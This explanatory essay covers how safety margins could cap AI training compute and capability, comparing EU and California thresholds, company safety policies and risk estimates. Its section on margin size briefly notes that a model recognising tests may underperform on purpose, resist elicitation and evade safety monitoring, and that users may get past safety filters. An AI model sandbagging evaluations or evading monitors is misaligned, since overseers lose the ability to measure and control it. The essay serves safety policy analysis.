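# Safety margins as caps on AI capability and compute

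## How a safety margin becomes a cap

A safety margin is the gap between the load that engineers permit and the load at which they expect something to break. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will fail under 60 tonnes may post a limit of 20 tonnes, because the calculation could be wrong and steel weakens with age. Some advanced AI researchers and developers want to limit AI similarly. They would estimate how far AI can go before it becomes unacceptably dangerous, set a limit below that point, and forbid anyone to exceed it.

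The systems at issue are general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. To train a model, a developer has computers process an enormous number of examples and adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the examples. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that more computation in training has so far come with greater capability. It may also come with capabilities that almost nobody wants available to the public, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen.

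### The four steps

1. Choose a safety criterion, the technical condition that the rule should secure. It may be a maximum probability of a stated harm, as in aviation, where US regulators accept less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, a figure that appears in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).
2. Estimate the critical level, the value of compute, capability or risk at which the criterion would fail.
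3. Subtract a safety margin from the critical level.
4. Forbid going past the result. That result is the cap.

In symbols:

limit = critical level − margin

Compute needs a second version, because people reckon it in multiples (this model took ten times the arithmetic of that one):

limit = critical level ÷ margin factor

In an invented example, analysts estimate that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) would fail the safety criterion. A regulator chooses a margin factor of ten, so the cap is 10^27 ÷ 10 = 10^26 FLOP.

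The factor of ten is the size of mistake that the rule can absorb. Suppose the true critical level is 3 × 10^26, so that the analysts guessed more than three times too high. A developer who trains right up to the cap is still a factor of three short of danger. Suppose instead that the true level is 5 × 10^25. Then a developer who obeys the rule to the letter can use twice the amount at which the criterion fails. Plain subtraction would do much worse here. Taking 10^26 away from 10^27 leaves a cap of 9 × 10^26, which is too high as soon as the true level lies more than a tenth below the estimate. (On a logarithmic scale, where each step means ten times more, dividing is subtracting, 27 − 1 = 26, so the two formulas are really one.)

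Most of the difficulty is in step two. The Frontier Model Forum's brief cites a lack of historical data on AI disasters and the chance that failures will take new forms. A margin can make up for an error in the critical level only if there is some basis for estimating how large the error might be. Without that basis, the arithmetic above is almost useless, even though it is exact.

### Compute, tests and safeguards

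Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. A large practical advantage of regulating it is that developers know it early, whereas they learn what a model can do only by testing it. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the reasoning behind the European Union's AI Act that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so a developer should know before the model is finished whether its training compute will pass a given figure.

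The compute total depends on which activities are counted, so the same model could have different totals under the AI Act and California's SB 53. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes every activity meant to make the model more capable before release, such as pre-training (the first and broadest stage), fine-tuning (later training on narrower material) and synthetic data generation, in which a model writes training material. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and "other material modifications", but doesn't mention synthetic data.

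Better training methods weaken a fixed cap, because they produce the same capability with fewer operations. If a new method needs only a third of the arithmetic, 10^26 FLOP with the new method is equivalent to 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old one. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for such improvements, so that equal values mean roughly equal capability. In the invented example, suppose methods improve threefold every year. A developer who stays at the cap of 10^26 FLOP then reaches the critical level, an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP, after a little more than two years without breaking any rule. A regulator could respond by lowering the cap each year, or by writing it in effective compute from the start. The second option is harder to apply, because the regulator can count operations but has to estimate the adjustment for better methods.

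A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, assessed one of its models partly through uplift trials, which examine how much access to the model helps a novice with a dangerous task, and partly by having the model try to automate work on acquiring pathogens.

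Safeguards are measures that reduce the danger from an ability the model already has. A developer may restrict who can use the model, train it to refuse certain requests, or protect its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from theft. Safeguards can raise the critical level in the formula, so a well-guarded model can be more capable before the criterion fails.

A developer who wants others to accept that claim needs a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument applies only to that use, so one written for fifty vetted employees does not cover the general public.

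### Caps and trigger thresholds

A trigger threshold is a value at which duties such as testing or reporting begin. A developer who passes one must meet those duties but may continue, whereas a cap requires the developer to stop. The two are easy to confuse because a law can state either one as a number of FLOP. The best-known numbers in current law are trigger thresholds.

The EU's AI Act sets two compute thresholds. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the provider of a model above 10^23 FLOP must meet transparency obligations and comply with EU copyright law. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also ensure that the model is safe and secure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Pinsent Masons explains that the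 provider has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office and can argue that the model exceptionally presents no such risk. The Commission can also decide to put a model in this class regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The 10^25 threshold is therefore a default for classifying models, and crossing it does not require a provider to stop training.

California's SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or begin to (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, with civil penalties enforced by the state's Attorney General (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are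 in imminent danger. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. None of these duties bars a developer from training or releasing a model of any size. Brookings, a think tank, describes the approach as "structured transparency" that builds evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

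The cap in the invented example, which happens to match California's threshold, would prohibit a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In California, the developer can carry out the run, publish its report and release the model. In the EU, the developer notifies the AI Office, assesses and reduces the risks, and then puts the model on the market.

The two thresholds also rest on different reasoning. Lawmakers chose them to pick out the most advanced models of the day, not by subtracting a margin from a critical level, and such a number becomes outdated as ordinary models catch up. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety said so in a July 2025 statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the code assuming it would cover 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP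 within a few years, and they suggested raising the threshold, among other remedies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026, and the legal text of 27 July 2026 still has the old figure. California's law provides for a yearly review, starting by 1 January 2027, expressly to keep the definition at the frontier of development.

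A cap derived from a critical level should not rise just because more developers have reached it. If better methods mean that a danger which once took 10^27 FLOP now takes 3 × 10^26, the cap ought to come down. The same progress can therefore be a reason to raise a trigger threshold and to lower a cap, and anyone who treats the two as the same kind of number will move one of them in the wrong direction.

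Errors are also more tolerable in a trigger threshold than in a prohibition. A trigger set too low wastes time on harmless models, which is acceptable if the duties are light. The Frontier Model Forum regards compute as "at best" an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

### Five things to cap, and which caps exist

Compute is only one of the quantities to which the four steps can apply.

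| Object of the cap | Form of the limit | Status in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | No training run above a stated number of FLOP | Proposed |
| Model capability | No release, or no further development, past a stated ability without adequate safeguards | In force as company policy |
| Single actions | No action whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a stated value | Companies restrict dangerous uses; no numerical limit in the EU or California thresholds |
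| Division of compute | No more than a stated share of a developer's compute for one kind of work, such as research on more capable models | Proposed |
| Estimated risk | No continuing while the estimated risk of catastrophe exceeds a stated value | Numerical limits proposed; signatories of the EU code set their own criteria |

The formula fits some of these better than others. Developers mostly describe capability in words, and a number can't be subtracted from a description such as "helps a novice to create a known biological threat". To leave a margin, the developer has to choose a weaker ability that should appear earlier, and stop there. With estimated risk, step two is nearly unnecessary, because the critical level is the criterion itself. The uncertainty is instead about how much risk there is at present. One measure of this is the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe, given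 that none has happened yet.

Companies have written most of the caps now in force for themselves. METR compared twelve developers' safety policies in December 2025. Nine had capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place even during development, which Fortune (2026) describes as a pledge to pause development until the company can build better controls. These caps are conditional, because the developer may proceed once the safeguards are good enough.

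A company can also rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic has since done with the version that METR counted. SB 53 makes this somewhat harder by requiring large developers in California to comply with the frameworks they publish and to publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer that promised to halt at some level and then continued would presumably be in breach, unless it had changed the promise first.

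The EU's code of practice comes closer to the four steps. Under its fourth commitment, as presented in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories specify in advance what systemic risk they will accept, determine whether a model stays within it, and use the result to decide whether to proceed with development, sale or use. However, the code is voluntary, and AI Frontiers points out that companies keep discretion over what risk is acceptable and that the code doesn't cover models they use only internally. Sources also disagree about how much legal protection signatories get. AI Frontiers expected regulators to presume that a company following the code complies with the AI Act. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with later updates, that presumption applies only to companies that follow formal European standards, and the Commission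 has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Its first formal step came on 29 August, when the AI Office sent binding requests for information, some of them about safety and outside evaluation. If the answers fall short, the office can follow up with its own evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Restricting one model after an investigation differs from setting a standing cap that every developer knows beforehand.

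Caps on training compute remain proposals. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues for a treaty under which an international body would enforce a ban on large-scale training. It draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. One proposed cap is 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's systemic-risk duties begin. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research.

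## Choosing the safety criterion

Nobody can estimate a critical level before choosing a safety criterion. People care about harm, but while a model is still in training, nobody can measure the harm it will do. Regulators and developers therefore have to translate the harm they will tolerate into something they can measure.

### From tolerated harm to compute

Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses a model to kill more than a thousand people. (The numbers here are invented.) Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year would try, so the model may add no more than 1 in 200,000 to each group's chance of success. The analysts then judge which ability would add that much, perhaps the ability to correct a novice's mistakes in growing a virus. They pick a test of that ability and a score at which a model probably has it. If they want a limit that applies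 before training starts, they also estimate how much compute it takes to reach that score.

The chain runs from harm to probability, capability, test score and compute. Each is easier to measure than the one before it, but a poorer guide to the danger. A model can pass a written test and still be little use in a real laboratory. Even a real capability may lead to no deaths, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what they can already do, and how well society has prepared. For these reasons, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute a very imperfect one.

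Errors also multiply along the chain. If the steps from probability to capability, capability to score, and score to compute could each throw the final figure off by a factor of three, together they could throw it off by a factor of 27, which is more than a margin factor of ten would cover.

### Stating the limit as a risk

Koessler and colleagues want the chain to start from an explicit risk threshold, a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm. Other industries have such thresholds. Aviation, for example, has a limit of one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, a common rule requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate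 to the benefit.

Such a number means little unless it specifies which harms it covers and over what period. US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches (debris, toxic release and blast). They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is almost the same as the old total of 90 in a million, even though it is more than three times each old limit. A limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

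For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit how much AI increases the risk. It is unclear whether the baseline for measuring that increase should include the risk from competitors' models. If it does, every developer can excuse a reckless release by pointing to the reckless releases it expects from others.

Copying a number from another industry doesn't settle how strict to be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues report range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Some regulators are also disproportionately strict about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident with 10 × N deaths is a yearly probability of

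10^-5 ÷ N²

The formula gives a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times rarer. For a million deaths, the limit would be 1 in 10^15 per year, and no developer could demonstrate that it met that limit.

Koessler and colleagues still see several advantages in risk thresholds. Developers can measure biological and cyber risks in the same unit, so they don't accidentally accept far more danger in one area than in another. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. Developers remain free to find cheaper ways to meet the limit.

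A developer can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating a model's risk before release, comparing the estimate with the threshold, and adding safeguards until the estimate is low enough. A developer or regulator can also use it indirectly, by working out in advance which capability would push the risk too high and making that the capability threshold. Developers then only have to test for the capability. Koessler and colleagues recommend mainly indirect use for now, because tests of capability are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. They would also allow direct use, but in neither case should the risk threshold alone decide the matter. Until risk estimates improve enough to support a cap, it would be a trigger threshold, and exceeding it might oblige a company to notify its regulator or run more tests.

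### Cyberattacks: from dollars to a test

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to carry out the indirect method with actual numbers. Their goal is a set of floors, minimum standards that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. For each type of attack, they calculate

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

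They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion) and divide it among ten types of attack. For phishing for passwords, for example, they estimate 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed, causing another $19.2 billion of harm.

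The same calculation for all ten types gives $67.9 billion of added harm a year if the public can use the model through an online interface. Multipliers then give the estimates for other ways of releasing it.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone, with the weights free to download | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through an online interface | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
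| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Safeguards would have to cut dangerous use to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9) to get below $1 billion.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that little of this rests on data. They themselves chose the division among attack types, the effects of AI and the release multipliers. They count no benefit from AI that helps defenders. For break-ins at large companies, they use a 60% chance of success from a simulation. Multiplying estimates for each phase of an attack gives 8.4%, and they leave the sevenfold gap unresolved. They also concede that California's $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas theirs is a yearly total. About 73% of the $67.9 billion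 comes from common crimes such as phishing, which are costly in total but are not what most people mean by a catastrophe.

Another weakness is that the calculation covers only the extra attempts. If existing phishers also used the model and had the same 12% success rate, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion, not $19.2 billion.

The proposed floor is based on a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, and it doesn't depend on any of these dollar amounts. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). No model managed this before 2026. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The floor would have applied to both companies,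 whereas under their own rules OpenAI had to add safeguards at that point and Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

This is a reasonable tripwire because people can easily agree on whether a model has completed the attack, but it has two problems. Anterola and colleagues want to avoid reacting to a single lucky success, so they require the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they name (Clopper–Pearson), one success in ten puts the lower end at about 0.25%, so a single success is enough. The larger problem is that the floor is inconsistent with the harm model. By their own figures, a model that never completes the attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year under public access, about fifty times their reference level. Either the harm model is badly off or the floor is far too high, and the derivation doesn't show which.

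### Biological weapons: no number yet

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but count casualties. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring the agent, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. The attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given success at the earlier ones. If attackers have alternative routes through a stage, the chance of completing that stage is higher than for any single route. For example, two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% chance of completing the stage.

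They do not arrive at a floor for biological risk. Cybercrime leaves victims, reports and repair bills, so experts can eventually check their estimates against data. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that all three terms of the formula are guesses, and experts have too few attacks to check them against.

The available tests don't fill the gap. On one virology test, leading models score about 52% against roughly 22% for experts, but the test mainly covers the enhancement stage. Anthropic ran trials closer to the full process. Claude Opus 4 raised the scores of participants' protocols by a factor of 1.82, and Opus 4.5 raised them by a factor of 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of two. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that these trials were small and had no confidence intervals, and that a model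 which recognises a test may perform below its ability.

They offer a specification for a future floor. It would apply when simulations based on expert estimates show that a model raises the chance of a successful attack by more than a set factor, for example two, at the 90th percentile of the results. The improvement would have to come mainly from acquisition, preparation and delivery, where the obstacles are physical or depend on hands-on skill. The overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles it, and they are not quite right to argue that gains at the easier stages leave it unchanged. The better reason to watch the hard stages is that they have more room to improve. A stage with a 50% chance of success can at most double, but one with a 1% chance can rise a hundredfold.

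### Automated AI research: a limit on speed

Automated AI research, in which models build better models, could speed up every other danger and leave less time to prepare defences, though it harms no one directly. Because it has no precedent, Anterola and colleagues look for a single threshold that fits all the ones already published by three companies, rather than trying to estimate expected harm.

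Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth, if automation is a plausible cause. OpenAI's is a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating". If "several months" means three, the first two imply the same amount of extra progress:

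- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months
- OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

The proposed floor follows OpenAI's version. A model crosses it by making AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Anterola and colleagues would measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

They try it on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the index. Mythos scored 161 in April 2026, about 134 days after Opus 4.5 scored 145, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.66 times as fast as the trend, well below five times. The rate had more than doubled, but the faster pace had not lasted the full year in Anthropic's definition.

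Anterola and colleagues admit that a jump in the index may come from more compute rather than automation, and that scores depend on the tests and tools used. The measure also records progress that developers made before the new model was available to help them. A more basic limitation is that the figure of five times the trend comes from what companies have already accepted, and nobody has worked out how much danger it allows.

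### Whether catastrophe is too uncertain to regulate by

This supports the objection that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base a law on it. AI lacks the kind of evidence used in aviation. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so nobody can verify the limit by watching one aircraft. But engineers can calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and roughly check the result against the accident record of a large fleet.

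AI has no comparable record, and researchers have a poor understanding of why models fail. Koessler and colleagues add that neither companies nor governments have all the information, because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the people who might misuse them. Two careful teams could easily reach estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand, and a company that wants to release its model would have an incentive to prefer the lower one.

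The reply is that a capability threshold rests on the same judgement, but leaves it unstated. A company that will release any model below a certain ability has decided that the risk below that point is acceptable, even if it never writes down a probability. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies already make such choices implicitly whenever they develop and deploy models.

AI companies rarely state their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they will accept. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many companies use words such as "severe"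 or "acceptable" in their policies without saying how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders then cannot examine the tolerance, or notice when a company quietly relaxes it. The scores depend on the assessors' judgement, and the criteria follow a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had earlier proposed with others. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its score suggests.

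The reply shows that a capability threshold doesn't avoid the question of acceptable risk, but it doesn't make the probabilities any more reliable. Capability thresholds still have one advantage, because people whose risk estimates differ by a factor of a thousand can agree on whether a model completed a 32-step attack. It therefore makes sense to debate risk openly when setting the threshold, and then to use capability tests for individual decisions. This is not yet possible for biological weapons, because no adequate test exists.

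### What experts agree on

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts about many of these choices for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a white paper hosted by the University of Oxford. They invited 379 people, mostly from an OECD expert network, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some. A separate public consultation from late July to 1 October drew 45 people.

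The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how they are set (1.54). They firmly rejected leaving the choice to AI companies alone (−1.43). They wanted risk thresholds to inform release decisions (1.22), but their average was 0.00 on whether exceeding a threshold should automatically block a release. They were about as worried about the limits of capability tests (1.21) as about the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23), which suggests that using capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds removes less of the difficulty than one might hope.

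The statement that some thresholds should use training compute had the widest spread of answers in the survey, and agreement with it averaged only 0.28. Supporters in the consultation valued compute because it is available before a model exists and is easy to count. Critics said that developers can game it and that better methods soon make any compute threshold obsolete. Participants from companies leaned against using compute even to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), whereas everyone else leaned in favour (0.79).

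There was much more agreement that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk (1.20). That counts against a fixed ban on training runs above a certain size, unless its supporters can show that waiting for better evidence would be worse. The result is suggestive at best, since Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool and warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable.

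## How large the margin should be

A safety margin has to cover the difference between what a developer believes a model can do and what it can do by the time someone misuses it. Part of that difference is test error, because a test has a limited number of tasks and a model may do better or worse on them by chance. For example, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it completes about half of the software tasks that take a person that long. The estimate's range was 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of about 2.2 in either direction.

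Testers may also fail to bring out everything the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model can do when someone uses it with more skill or better tools.

Even an accurate test result goes out of date, because a model in training keeps improving between tests and people find better ways to use a finished model long after its release. Safeguards may also work less well than the developer assumed. If a company permits a more capable model because it has filters against misuse, and users learn to get past the filters, the true critical level is lower than the company calculated.

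### How the errors combine

Analysts can express each of these errors as a factor of effective compute. Suppose a test understates a model's effective compute by a factor of 2, and tools better than the testers' add a factor of 3. The model then performs as if it had 2 × 3 = 6 times the effective compute that the test indicated. The factors multiply because the tools improve on the model's actual capability, which the test understated.

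The figures below are invented. They describe a developer that tests its model after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The testing schedule fixes the growth row. In every other row, there is a 1 in 20 chance of something worse than the bad case.

| Source of error | Typical factor | Bad case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth between tests | 4 | 4 |
| Test error | 1 | 2 |
| Elicitation gap | 1.5 | 3 |
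| Improvements after training | 2.5 | 5 |
| Weak safeguards | 1 | 2 |
| All five multiplied | 15 | 240 |

Growth is 4 in both columns because the full increase has always happened just before the next test.

A cautious regulator might choose a margin factor of 240. But the other four errors would rarely all be so bad at once. Each bad case is one doubling worse than the typical case. If the errors are independent, and follow a bell curve when measured in doublings, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

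√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 doublings, or a factor of 4

margin factor = 15 × 4 = 60

If the critical level is 10^27 FLOP, a margin factor of 60 would require the developer to stop once a test placed the model at about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and a factor of 240 at about 4.2 × 10^24. Under the same assumptions, a factor of 60 fails 1 time in 20 and a factor of 240 about 1 time in 2,000. The stricter standard may well be right for a catastrophe, but a wider margin also delays useful models, so a regulator should choose it deliberately rather than arrive at it by multiplying the bad cases together.

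The same correction applies to the chain from harm to compute, where three threefold errors multiplied to 27. If each error had a 1 in 20 chance of being threefold or larger, and the errors were independent, the combined error would have a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding a factor of about 6.7. A margin factor of ten would cover an error of that size.

Assuming the errors are independent is optimistic, though. A model that recognises tests and underperforms on them could score too low, resist attempts to bring out its skills, and evade the monitoring that serves as a safeguard, all for the same reason. If all four errors rise and fall together, the 1 in 20 case is 240 after all. But counting the same thing twice can make the margin too large. For example, a better search tool might be counted both in the elicitation gap and as an improvement after training.

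### Measuring improvements after training

There is some evidence about how large one of these factors is. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Different techniques help with different tasks, so they converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute C and measure how well it performs with the technique. They then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to perform equally well:

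compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Toolformer, for instance, is a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
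| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics tests | About 10% | Unchanged |
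| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. At that price, 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, so many people besides the original developer could afford to improve a model they have access to. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting at a lower level of capability than the one that currently looks hazardous.

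These gains can't be used directly to set a margin. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the figures are lower bounds, because the published results show only that an improved model beat some larger one. It is also unclear how much several techniques achieve together, or whether the gains grow with model size, though step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more. Developers were already using many such techniques in 2023, so the figures are a better guide to what a new technique might add than to how much more a current model could gain.

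The InstructGPT row shows the most important limitation. Its gain of 3,900 applies to one kind of task and many others don't improve at all, whereas 3,900 times the training compute would improve performance much more broadly. Such narrow gains overstate the margin needed for a cap on overall capability. But many dangers are also narrow, such as help with making a chemical weapon, where the relevant figure is the gain on chemistry, and that could be far above the average. A cap on one dangerous ability may therefore need a wider margin than a cap on general capability.

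### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model reached the level of real concern, and aimed for a sixfold safety margin between the two. It estimated effective compute by tracking how model performance, such as error in predicting text, improved with scale.

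Suppose a model is just short of the warning level when Anthropic tests it, at about a sixth of the effective compute that would be dangerous. Before the next test, it can grow fourfold, to four sixths of the dangerous level. The factor left over is

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

This remaining factor of 1.5 had to cover any other errors. On its own, it would not cover the typical elicitation gap and later improvements in the invented example, which have a combined factor of 3.75.

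Anthropic allowed for some of these errors elsewhere in the policy. It counted a model as dangerous if someone could bring out the dangerous ability with techniques costing less than 1% of the training cost, and most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed falls below that line. Its sample tests of autonomy were also strict, since a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks was enough for a warning. The policy therefore covered the cheap techniques of the day quite well, but the buffer had to cover any techniques invented later.

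If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. It could write new tests and resume training if it found that the old tests had left a more than sixfold buffer. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic had to lock down access to the weights immediately and consider deleting them. It expected that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer or tests at every doubling of effective compute.

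Anthropic removed the sixfold figure in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. Anthropic also dropped the 1% allowance. It instead required testers to match the effort expected of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. It kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the three-month one to six months, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to do more thorough tests and improve their methods.

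The current version took effect on 8 July 2026 and has no numerical buffer. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models will not cause a catastrophe, but does not specify how far below the danger level a model must be.

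An example in the policy illustrates how much can change between reports. Anthropic imagines a baseline year in which training compute triples and better methods triple what developers get from it, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, it grows threefold in six months. At double the rate of progress, as in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and ninefold in six months, and the six-month growth alone would exceed the old buffer. The extra analyses reduce this problem, but they depend on the company noticing that a model is significantly more capable.

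Anthropic had a fair reason for dropping the number, since six was little more than an educated guess. But uncertainty about the right size of a margin is a reason to make it larger, and Anthropic could have published a cautious figure and explained how rough it was. People could at least argue that six was too small, and it's much harder to dispute the size of a margin described only in words.

### What the EU code requires

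Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must apply a safety margin, but they choose its size. In the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the acceptance criteria under the fourth commitment are normally risk tiers, which must be measurable and defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and includes a margin in that decision.

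The margin has to suit the risk in question and take account of possible limitations, changes and uncertainties in

- the sources of risk, for example if the model improves after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example if testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, which someone may get around, switch off or subvert.

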